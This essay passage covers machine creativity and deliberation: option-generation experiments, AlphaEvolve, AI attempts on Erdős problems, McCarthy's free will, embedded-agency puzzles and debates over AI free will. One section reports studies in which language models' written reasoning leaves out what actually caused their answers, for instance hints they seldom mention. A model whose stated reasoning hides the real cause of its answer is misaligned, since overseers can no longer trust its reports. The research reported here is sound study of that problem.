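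Turing recognised that surprise shows only that a result is new to the person surprised, and he expected critics to attribute his own surprise to a creative act on his part. His proposal for machines that learn is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, and expected that its teacher would often know little about what was happening inside it. Such a machine would still follow its original rules of learning, but its later behaviour would depend on experiences that nobody had put into those rules. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* similarly argues that a machine's true designer is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

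This makes it quite easy for a machine to produce something new to its designer. If the chess machine learns that a bishop is worth 3.3 pawns and its designer never thought so, that value is new to the designer. Lovelace's claim would be true only if "order" covered instructions such as "try things and keep what works", and it would then be compatible with machines finding things that nobody knew.

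### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the same idea to human thought in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought* (1960). He held that every real gain in knowledge needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. In evolution these are mutation, survival and inheritance. In thinking, a person tries out actions on an inner model of the world and keeps those that fit a criterion. Unlike the homeostat, she can reject an option without carrying it out.

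Campbell chose the word "blind" over "random". A variation is blind if the process that produces it does not use information about which variations will succeed. A radar beam sweeping the horizon is blind in this sense, although its path is regular, because it points in each direction whether or not a ship is there. So Campbell could accept Bigelow's point about systematic search, since counting up from 51 is as blind as throwing dice.

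The nurse's idea doesn't look blind, since it fitted her situation closely and she did not consider irrelevant options first. Campbell answered that people do take short cuts, but that earlier blind variation and selection produced the knowledge behind them. She might have learned as a child that sharing settles many quarrels, after trying several things that didn't.

That is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a wild idea counts as blind variation and a well-aimed one counts as the product of earlier blind variation. The theory is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that nobody can foresee what lies beyond everything they know. We can still study how well aimed people's first ideas are, and what guides them, without tracing the knowledge behind them back to childhood.

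### What comes to mind

People deciding what to cook tonight could in principle consider thousands of dishes, but they usually think of only a few. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people use two kinds of value. An action's *cached* value is a stored estimate of how good it has generally been, while its *context-specific* value is how good it would be now. For someone who loves steak, cooking it might have a high cached value but a low context-specific value when a guest is vegetarian. The researchers suggest that cached value largely determines which options come to mind, and that people then use context-specific value to choose among them.

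They tested this in nine experiments with a total of 3,972 participants after exclusions. In the first, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had thirty seconds to decide what to cook, and then listed every dish they had thought of.

| Dishes | Rated above the midpoint | Rated below it |
|---|---|---|
| Came to mind, rated for general liking | 66% | 13% |
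| Came to mind, rated for suitability that night | 49% | 33% |
| Finally chosen, rated for suitability that night | 85% | 3% |

So people tended to think of dishes they liked, many of which they couldn't sensibly eat, and then picked out the suitable ones. Suitability also influenced what came to mind, but less, perhaps because people can search their memories directly for soft or dry food.

People's tastes and tonight's needs might still be connected, so Morris and colleagues also created values from scratch. In three experiments with a total of 1,023 people, they randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points. Participants learned the values by repeatedly choosing between pairs of months. The experimenters then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more were still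 more likely to come to mind, but a month's old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it after thinking of it.

Value had a real but modest influence on what came to mind. The coefficients that Morris and colleagues report imply that the odds of a 12-point month coming to mind were about 1.3 to 1.4 times the odds for a 1-point month. The very worst months also got a small boost, which suggests that extremes are memorable. In a further experiment with 1,787 people, the effect appeared again when the months had earned money but not when they had cost money, so high value isn't the whole explanation.

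People also found it hard to suppress this habit. In another experiment, some of the 387 participants were asked to name the dinner they would *least* like someone to cook for them, and others the dinner they would most like. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a dish they liked as people looking for a good one were to think of a dish they disliked. If people used value only as a label for searching their memories, they should have been able to search for low values as easily as for high ones.

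All these results depend on people reporting afterwards which options they had considered. This avoids disturbing them while they decide, but they may forget an option they dismissed in half a second.

The habit makes sense when thinking takes time. Morris and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 possible actions. Evaluating an action in context took 1 unit of time, carrying one out took 25, and looking up cached values took none. Unless cached and current values matched perfectly, the agents earned most by considering between 2 and 12 actions. Agents that considered all 1,000 had time to act only once, and those that relied on cached value alone chose badly too often.

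### First options in sport

Handball players have to think of options in a second or two. In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed players videos of attacks that stopped just as someone had to decide what to do with the ball. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally chose the one they thought best. They chose their first idea about 60 per cent of the time, and those who came up with only a few options tended to decide better.

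Johnson and Raab called this strategy the take-the-first heuristic. According to Raab and Gigerenzer's *The power of simplicity* (2015), a player's options come to mind in order of validity, starting with the one that experience has shown to be most likely to succeed. The player stops after two or three options and takes the first. A rival theory, based on how experts organise their memories, predicts that players who think of more options will perform better.

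Later experiments broadly support the heuristic. *Linking self-efficacy and decision-making processes in developing soccer players* (Musculus, Raab and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 72 basketball players aged 18 to 30. Players with more confidence in their own decisions stuck with their first option more often. A second basketball experiment replicated this result, but a softball experiment found no link between such confidence and how well people decided.

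The heuristic seems to describe children too. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues (2017), in *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, tested 97 boys aged 6 to 13 at a German soccer academy. The boys thought of 2.21 options per scene on average and chose their first 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent expected by chance. When they had 7.5 seconds instead of 30, they thought of fewer options (1.84 instead of 2.59) and their first ideas were better. The 2018 paper apparently reports on the same 97 boys, so the two papers aren't independent tests.

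The experiment's scoring gave the boys no credit for new options. Two coaches watched the same scenes, listed what they would consider doing and rated each option out of 10. Any option that did not appear on both coaches' lists scored zero, even if it was a brilliant pass that neither coach had thought of. The experiment therefore measures how quickly children arrive at options that experts already know.

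Chess is useful for studying new options because the quality of any legal move can be rated, including one that no coach would suggest. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) asked players at three skill levels to choose a move quickly, list other candidate moves and then choose the best one. But a chess move can be new only to the player, since the rules already define every legal move.

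### Recall or invention

These experiments are good evidence that generating options and choosing between them are partly separate processes, as Kalis and colleagues had argued. They are much weaker evidence about how people invent new options, because every participant already knew all twelve months, and the people naming the worst dinner were told to stick to normal meals. In the model that Morris and colleagues simulate, a list of *N* possible actions exists from the start, each with a stored value. An action that nobody has tried has no stored value, so a process that relied only on past value would have no basis for generating it.

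The model could do better if the nurse stored values for recipes such as "split it", like those in the library of Bratman's planner, as well as for particular actions. A recipe that has often worked could then come to mind when two hospitals want her. The experiments don't test this, but a researcher could have half the participants spend an hour on puzzles solved by splitting things, and the other half on puzzles solved by taking turns. If cached values bring recipes to mind, the two groups should suggest different solutions to the nurse's problem.

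Even then, we would have to explain how someone came to apply "split it" to a job. People may split cakes, bills and taxi fares for years without thinking of a job as something they could split.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, combines variation and selection on a large scale. As Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, it works in a loop:

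1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results automatically.
2. A language model reads some of the better programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The system runs each changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, and draws on them for the next round.

Its best-known result concerns multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers, or matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices in 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice does the four-by-four case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. (An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1.)

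Saving one multiplication compounds for larger matrices, because they can be cut into blocks and multiplied by the same method. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes 49<sup>5</sup>, or about 282 million, multiplications by Strassen's method and 48<sup>5</sup>, or about 255 million, by the new one.

The method was new to AlphaEvolve and to the people who built it, but the description already covered it as a possibility. Any method of this type with 48 multiplications is a list of 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 numbers, which specify how to combine the matrix entries before multiplying and the products afterward. Mathematicians had known for decades that a good method might exist among these lists, but nobody could search them well enough.

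AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the 2,304 numbers rather than guessing them directly. Some of its changes altered the loss function, which measured the search program's progress. This is very close to what Ashby had in mind in 1952. The researchers fixed the final test, an exact method with as few multiplications as possible, and the system found better intermediate criteria than the ones they had given it.

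However, its variations were not blind in Campbell's sense, because the language model had learned from a vast amount of human code and mathematics, and its proposals were far better than random edits. Selection also mattered, since results got clearly worse when the researchers switched off the evolutionary part and kept giving the model the same starting program.

### Open problems from Erdős

People choose which successes to announce, so a famous result is weak evidence of how often machines find something new. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried to measure this with a fixed set of unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected 68 of the 652 still open, based on their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

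According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Of the five models that had tried by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

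In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. Those attempts were less systematic, so they don't count towards its score, but they show how much the outcome varied. It solved one problem in all six attempts, and two others in only one attempt out of three. Variety between attempts was useful here, because repeating an identical attempt would have been pointless. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, because most of the money went on failures.

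The first problem in Bloom's catalogue, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that for *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

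Bloom chose the problems, Erdős had set the goal of solving them decades earlier, and Lean was used to check the proofs. None of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, so these five solutions were new to the designer as well as to the system. They were not new to a description that covers every possible Lean proof, because each proof is a finite string in a language with fixed rules, and a program that listed every possible string would eventually reach it. But they may be new to a description in terms of the concepts mathematicians think with, since a proof might introduce a concept that no mathematician had used before. Epoch AI says that mathematicians will have to digest the solutions before we know what they contain.

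The low score also reflects the conditions of the test, since translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep earlier result.

The number of solved problems soon rose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month accounted for many of those solutions. The score of 2 out of 68 is therefore better read as one system's result on its first attempt, with $300 per problem, than as a limit on what machines can find.

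### Ideas that users supply

It is fairly clear in mathematics whether anyone already had the answer, but this can be harder to tell in laboratory science. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists then says they had studied the enzyme for years and had shared their findings with the model.

If the biologists are right, the definition of "new to the designer" has a gap, because it covers only the people who built or trained the system, and the biologists did neither. If they told the model the central idea, the model didn't originate it, just as the nurse wouldn't have originated the idea of a shared post if her tutor had suggested it. We should therefore ask whether *anyone* supplied the option, including the people using the system.

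The idea could still come partly from scientists and partly from a model. The scientists might notice something odd and the model might produce the explanation, or the other way round. To divide the credit, we would need a dated record of what the biologists told the model and what it added. Without that record, the company's announcement would be weak evidence about where new ideas come from, however important the enzyme was.

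### Who set the goal, and who set the test

The human and machine cases differ less in how much variety they involve than in who decided what would count as a good result.

| Case | Goal | Test of success | Novelty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months experiments | Experimenters | Position of the third letter | None, since people already knew every month |
| AlphaEvolve | Its researchers | Exactness and number of multiplications | New to the designer |
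| Erdős problems | Erdős, then Bloom | Lean's checker | New to the designer |
| Shared post | The nurse | Her pay and her mother's evenings | New to the nurse, and to a list of only the two jobs and refusing both |

In the two machine cases, someone else supplied a precise test before the search began. The nurse's tests were her own plans to pay off the flat and to cook for her mother. That is a difference in whose goal it is, and it doesn't show that her idea came about by a different kind of process, since AlphaEvolve could in principle search just as well for an arrangement that met both conditions.

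The strongest kind of novelty remains the hardest to assess. Suppose a program starts with three possibilities: the first job, the second, or neither. It is also instructed to try treating something whole as divisible if it gets stuck, and it keeps any change that produces an option that passes the nurse's tests. It might try dividing the hospitals or the week, but only dividing the week would help. The original description did not include the shared post, so selection would have found a new description as well as a new option.

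Kauffman and Roli would reply, as they do about the uses of a screwdriver, that the programmer had to think of divisibility first. That is true, so the shared post can be stated in terms of the enlarged program. But if the nurse's idea came from a habit of splitting things, it can also be stated in terms of what she already had. No mechanism can produce an option that cannot be stated in terms of anything already in the system, and it isn't clear that a human mind can either. A fairer comparison would give the program and the nurse the same list, let both use whatever recipes they had learned elsewhere, and see which of them noticed that a week can be divided.

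## Artificial agents that weigh options

A program selects among options by computation, which is deterministic on an ordinary computer. If such a program really weighs its options, then a deterministic mechanism can weigh options, whether or not nurses are deterministic mechanisms too. People who agree completely about how a program works can still disagree about whether it chooses.

### A program with alternatives

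The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that chess programs have a simple kind of free will. His paper *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions it could take and what each would lead to. It then takes the action whose result it prefers.

Let Result(*a*, *s*) be the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*. With two possible actions, the rule is

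Choose(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*) = *a*<sub>1</sub> if the agent prefers Result(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *s*) to Result(*a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*), and otherwise *a*<sub>2</sub>

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he takes the first. The function Result gives the consequences of each action, and a separate rule determines which one John takes. His decision is therefore deterministic, but he reaches it using a description of the world that contains two possibilities. John computes and compares these possibilities himself, whereas List's agent-level possibilities depend on how we describe an agent.

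McCarthy's test therefore concerns how a program works as well as what it does. Two tic-tac-toe programs could play identically even if one compares the consequences of each move and the other looks up each position in a table that lists the move to make. Only the first would have free will in his sense. Similarly, someone can protect her eyes by blinking, without comparing any alternatives, or by weighing the advantages of pushing through some bushes against the risk of injury. Both count as avoiding an injury in Dennett's sense, but only the second involves comparing alternatives, so McCarthy's test is closer to what we mean by deliberation.

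McCarthy also proposed an experiment to test whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six adjustable baffles in turn and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, he would conclude that it could predict the bounces. The experimenter would have to rule out shortcuts, though, since an ape could pass by watching only the last baffle if that one decided where the prize went.

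If we gave McCarthy's program the nurse's problem, we would have to supply both the list of jobs and her preference between the results. McCarthy leaves a substantial theory of preference to others. His program therefore shows how a deterministic system can select among options, but not how it could decide what matters to it or add a new option, such as a shared post, to the list.

McCarthy treats Result(*a*, *s*) as an approximate situation that the agent uses to decide, since it cannot be a complete state of the world. He thought that finding the right kind of approximation was part of the problem of building human-level AI. Finding it is especially hard when the agent is part of the situation it is reasoning about.

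### The five-and-ten problem

Greedy John never has to consider what John is going to do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, examine agents that can reason about their own programs. In their central example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whichever amount it takes. It decides as follows:

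1. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*".
2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

We would expect the agent to take the ten. But if it searches long enough, it will prove statement *P*: "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0."

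The second half of *P* can be true even though it looks false, because in standard logic "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the agent takes the five, then "if I take the ten I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the ten I get a million".

This makes *P* true if the agent takes the five, but doesn't yet explain why it would. That follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a suitable formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. The argument goes like this:

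1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*.
2. The agent will find it and, because 5 is more than 0, will take the five.
3. It will then get 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. It will not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
6. The agent's formal system can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. The agent takes the five.

More thinking does not help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake. Using probabilities instead of proofs does not help either, because to calculate the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the ten, the agent has to divide by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it won't, the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

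Because of this problem, a programmer has to define "could have done otherwise." Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, and ask which others it "could have taken" and what would then have happened. A compatibilist can simply say that the nurse would have earned more if she had taken the city job, but an artificial agent needs a method that produces such statements and excludes ones like *P*.

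Kapitan and Pereboom required that a deliberator not be certain which action she will take. The five-and-ten agent shows what can go wrong when an agent becomes certain before it has finished deciding. People seem to cope better with such certainty. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. That prediction is odd but harmless, because she still sees that taking the $5 would leave her with less money.

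### Repairs and their limits

One repair is to treat the agent's action as if it came from outside the world. An agent using causal decision theory does this with a diagram of causes and effects. It removes the links leading into its action, sets the action to each possible value, and works out what follows. Taking the ten then leads to $10, whatever the agent was going to do.

Soares and Fallenstein object that a real machine's action comes from many transistors, so it is not a single point in a diagram. If some calculations make the machine overheat, a diagram without the transistors may not show that effect.

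Cutting the links also gives strange results when an agent meets an exact copy of itself. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats the probability *p* that its copy cooperates as fixed, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets 1 when they could have had 2. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational, because neither copy can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should cooperate, because the two actions are bound to match.

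Another approach is to keep the links and estimate what the world is probably like if the agent takes each action. This avoids 0/0 as long as the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do. But suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent and nothing to a damaged one. Because the agent goes right only when it is damaged, it correctly infers that it will get nothing if it goes right. It therefore keeps taking the left path, even though a working agent would get 10 by going right.

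An agent that reasons this way can also be exploited. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the agent will do. She asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. When the request arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. On average, an agent that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

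Two papers from 2025 develop this approach further. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is part of the universe it predicts, and uses conditional probabilities to estimate the consequences of its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* investigates agents that explain their own actions by the same rules they use to explain their observations. It notes that people had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct design of this kind would fail.

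We could also force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns the consequences from experience. This often works, but an unpredictable action may have different consequences from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might go unpunished because no one could have predicted it. If the applicant learned from this that he could steal safely and made a policy of it, the interviewer would recognize this and not hire him.

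The repair with the strongest mathematical support is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any consequences, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent with sound logic never finds such a proof. This blocks the usual way of proving conditionals like *P*.

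Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proves that for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only this strategy or a close equivalent guarantees the best result. One equivalent is to look first for proofs of the best possible outcomes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes a related guarantee for agents in provability logic, given a strong enough consistency axiom.

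Benson-Tilsen admits that an agent following the "playing chicken" rule seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. The agent might also delete the rule if it could edit its own code, and the method is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

It is also hard to say what counts as an agent. Soares and Fallenstein apply a proof-based method to a program that always outputs "Low", when "High" would be best. Because the program provably never outputs "Medium", the statement "if it outputs Medium, the best outcome follows" is true, and the method may recommend Medium. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would be an agent. To work out what would have happened if the rock had chosen High, we would first have to decide what it means for a rock to choose.

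These problems are compatible with choice in deterministic systems, since a program that treats its action as an input will take the $10. But they show that someone has to specify the alternatives and what each would lead to, and that neither determinism nor randomness does this automatically. List's agent-level possibilities might establish that the $10 was available, but we would still need a way to rule out the claim that taking it would have led to $0.

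New options make the problem harder. One proposal, updateless decision theory, has an agent follow whatever policy would have seemed best before it observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier agent could foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on how a system works inside. By this measure, a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it has the goal helps us predict what it does.

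Suppose a robot in a corridor sees a parcel appear on its left or right, with equal probability, and then turns left or right. We want to know how far its goal is to reach the parcel. For each possible rate of success, we take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that we assume nothing about the robot except how well it pursues this goal. Statisticians measure randomness by entropy, which is why the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For this robot, the most random behaviour with a success rate of *q* is to turn towards the parcel with probability *q*, whichever side it is on. We then find the *q* that best predicts what the robot does, and compare its predictions with a coin toss. If the robot turns towards the parcel at rate *q*, the improvement in bits is

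1 + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*)

| How often the robot turns towards the parcel | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

A robot that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it reaches the parcel only half the time. It scores 0 for the goal of reaching the parcel and 1 for the goal of ending up on the left. If nothing the robot did affected whether it reached the parcel, it would also score 0 for that goal, because all behaviors would be equally successful.

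The measure deals with surplus goals much as Powers's test for a controlled quantity does. A robot that always reaches the parcel also always reaches the label on it, and it gets the same score for both goals until someone moves the label elsewhere. But because the measure depends only on behaviour, McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs would get identical scores. It measures how well a system pursues a goal, and a system can score highly without weighing options.

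Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully language models use their abilities to achieve a given goal. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. They also tested the models on parts of each task to estimate their abilities. For example, suppose a model can identify the tallest block nine times in ten when asked only to measure blocks. If it does so only six times in ten when the measuring is part of a larger task, it is apparently not using all its ability.

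Most of the models performed below what their abilities allowed. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts to try harder made only a moderate difference. This is evidence that goal-directedness and ability are partly separate. However, combining several steps may itself be an ability, and a model that lacked it would appear less goal-directed than it was.

### Reasoning written before the answer

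Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text may look like the nurse's week of deliberation, but a model could also settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Davidson's question about which of the nurse's reasons caused her letter applies here too. With a model, researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. These changes often altered the answer on some tasks but rarely on others. Larger models tended to depend on the text less, perhaps because they could find the answer without it.

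Other experiments change the question and leave the reasoning alone. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to the next question, even when that was wrong, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

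A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even if it leaves out another cause of that answer. Suppose the nurse asks a model which job to take and mentions that her best friend likes the city. The model writes three paragraphs about pay and recommends the city job. If deleting those paragraphs changes the recommendation, the reasoning made a difference, even if the friend's opinion led the model to focus on pay. Lanham's method tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, and the experiments with hints test whether it leaves out a cause. Deliberation requires only that the reasoning affect the answer. People's accounts of their own reasons are often incomplete too, as with Velleman's quarrel with his friend.

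A model might compare options in its internal calculations before it writes anything, even if its written reasoning has no effect on its choice. The experiments can therefore show that a model doesn't deliberate in its written reasoning, but not that it doesn't deliberate at all. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and the figures for current models may be quite different.

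### Free will for machines

List applies three conditions for free will to artificial systems. The first is intentional agency, or acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A common objection is that a language model only produces statistically likely text and may contradict itself from one prompt to the next. List replies that accurate internal representations could help a system to produce the right text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded positions in space and time. This is good evidence that the models have representations, but it does not show that they have goals.

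The second condition is alternative possibilities, which List again supports by appealing to what explanation requires. If we ask why a self-driving car went through a junction *instead of* stopping, we assume that it could have stopped. The five-and-ten problem is a reason for caution, because being able to ask this question does not give us a way to work out what would have followed if the car had stopped.

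The third is causal control, which requires a system's goals and representations to make the difference to what it does, as the nurse's belief did to her letter. Researchers can test this by changing what a system represents and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

List does not claim that any current system meets all three conditions. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela argues that some already do. His examples include Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to explore and build things in the computer game Minecraft. Martela says such agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from physical free will. List rejects the distinction because it might make the functional kind sound inferior, when in his view free will exists only at the level of agents.

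List and McCarthy disagree about chess programs. List thinks a deterministic rule that takes each position to the next explains a program just as well as calling it an agent that chooses, so we don't need to call it one. He adds in a footnote that if we have to mention the program's objective to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. That seems right for a program that looks ahead, because the only practical way to state which move it makes in every position is to say that it compares the results of the possible moves and takes the best.

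List also suggests that a system may count as choosing if it is too complex for us to explain in any other way. He treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, so a program wouldn't lose its free will if somebody found a simpler explanation. But we still need to know what agency consists in, and McCarthy's answer, that the system represents and compares alternatives, is more definite.

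### Objections from initiative and goals

Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, objects that machines do not act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He thinks we should instead describe people and the machine as collaborating. List replies that a system may have free will while it is active, even if it then waits for its next instruction like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. This example answers Nyholm's point about initiative, but not Jonas's complaint that the machine has no stake in the coastline.

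*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for conflating functional autonomy with strong free will, which the paper treats as separate levels. A system has functional autonomy if it pursues fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. It has strong free will only if it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. Moral responsibility, the third level, also requires sensitivity to norms and access to one's own reasons. The paper places all current AI systems at the first level and warns that placing them higher could let developers escape blame by saying that the system decided.

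The requirement about goals is the most important part of this criticism because List's three conditions don't include it. A route planner with fixed ends could in principle meet those conditions, but it could not give up a goal, as the nurse does when she stops caring about paying off her flat by forty. The paper also argues that a goal written by a developer does not originate with the system. That is true, but humans did not write their most basic goals either, so the origin of the goals is not enough to distinguish humans from such a system.

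The paper also claims that revising goals requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. It relies partly on studies showing that people ascribe free will to robots only if they think the robots are conscious. Those studies are evidence about how people use the term "free will", not about whether a system without feelings could revise its goals.

Some of its other objections do not fit List's text. It criticizes him for treating descriptions at the level of agents as only convenient summaries, but he argues that an agent's states are real and can cause what it does. The worry about blame is reasonable given how companies might behave, but List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity to think morally.

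### Disagreements about facts and about words

McCarthy and List could agree about everything a chess program does and still disagree about whether it has free will, because they differ on what the term should mean. The program has free will if the term means comparing alternatives before acting, but it may not if the term is reserved for systems that we cannot understand except as agents.

It is a question of fact whether a given system compares alternatives, whether its written reasoning changes its answer, whether its goals affect what it does, and whether it can come up with an option that nobody supplied. Behaviour alone may not settle whether it compares alternatives, as the two tic-tac-toe programs show, but researchers can examine the inner workings of an artificial system much more easily than those of a nurse's brain.

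Jaeger's claim that machines only mimic agency raises both a factual question and a question about words. His claim that algorithms cannot judge relevance as organisms do is factual, and an experiment could count against it. But if someone replied to every successful experiment that the program had still only *mimicked* the judgement, the disagreement would then be about words.

Goal revision is the clearest case where better evidence would help. Suppose an artificial agent is arranging transport for a wedding when it learns that the wedding has been called off. If it cancels the cars without being told to, it has given up a goal that no longer served a further purpose, such as helping the couple. The satellite navigation system could not do this. To find out whether the agent can also revise that further purpose, we would need a case in which helping the couple conflicted with something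 else it valued. It would have to resolve the conflict without a ready-made rule, then act on the result in later cases. People might still disagree about whether to call that a choice, but they would know what the agent had done.
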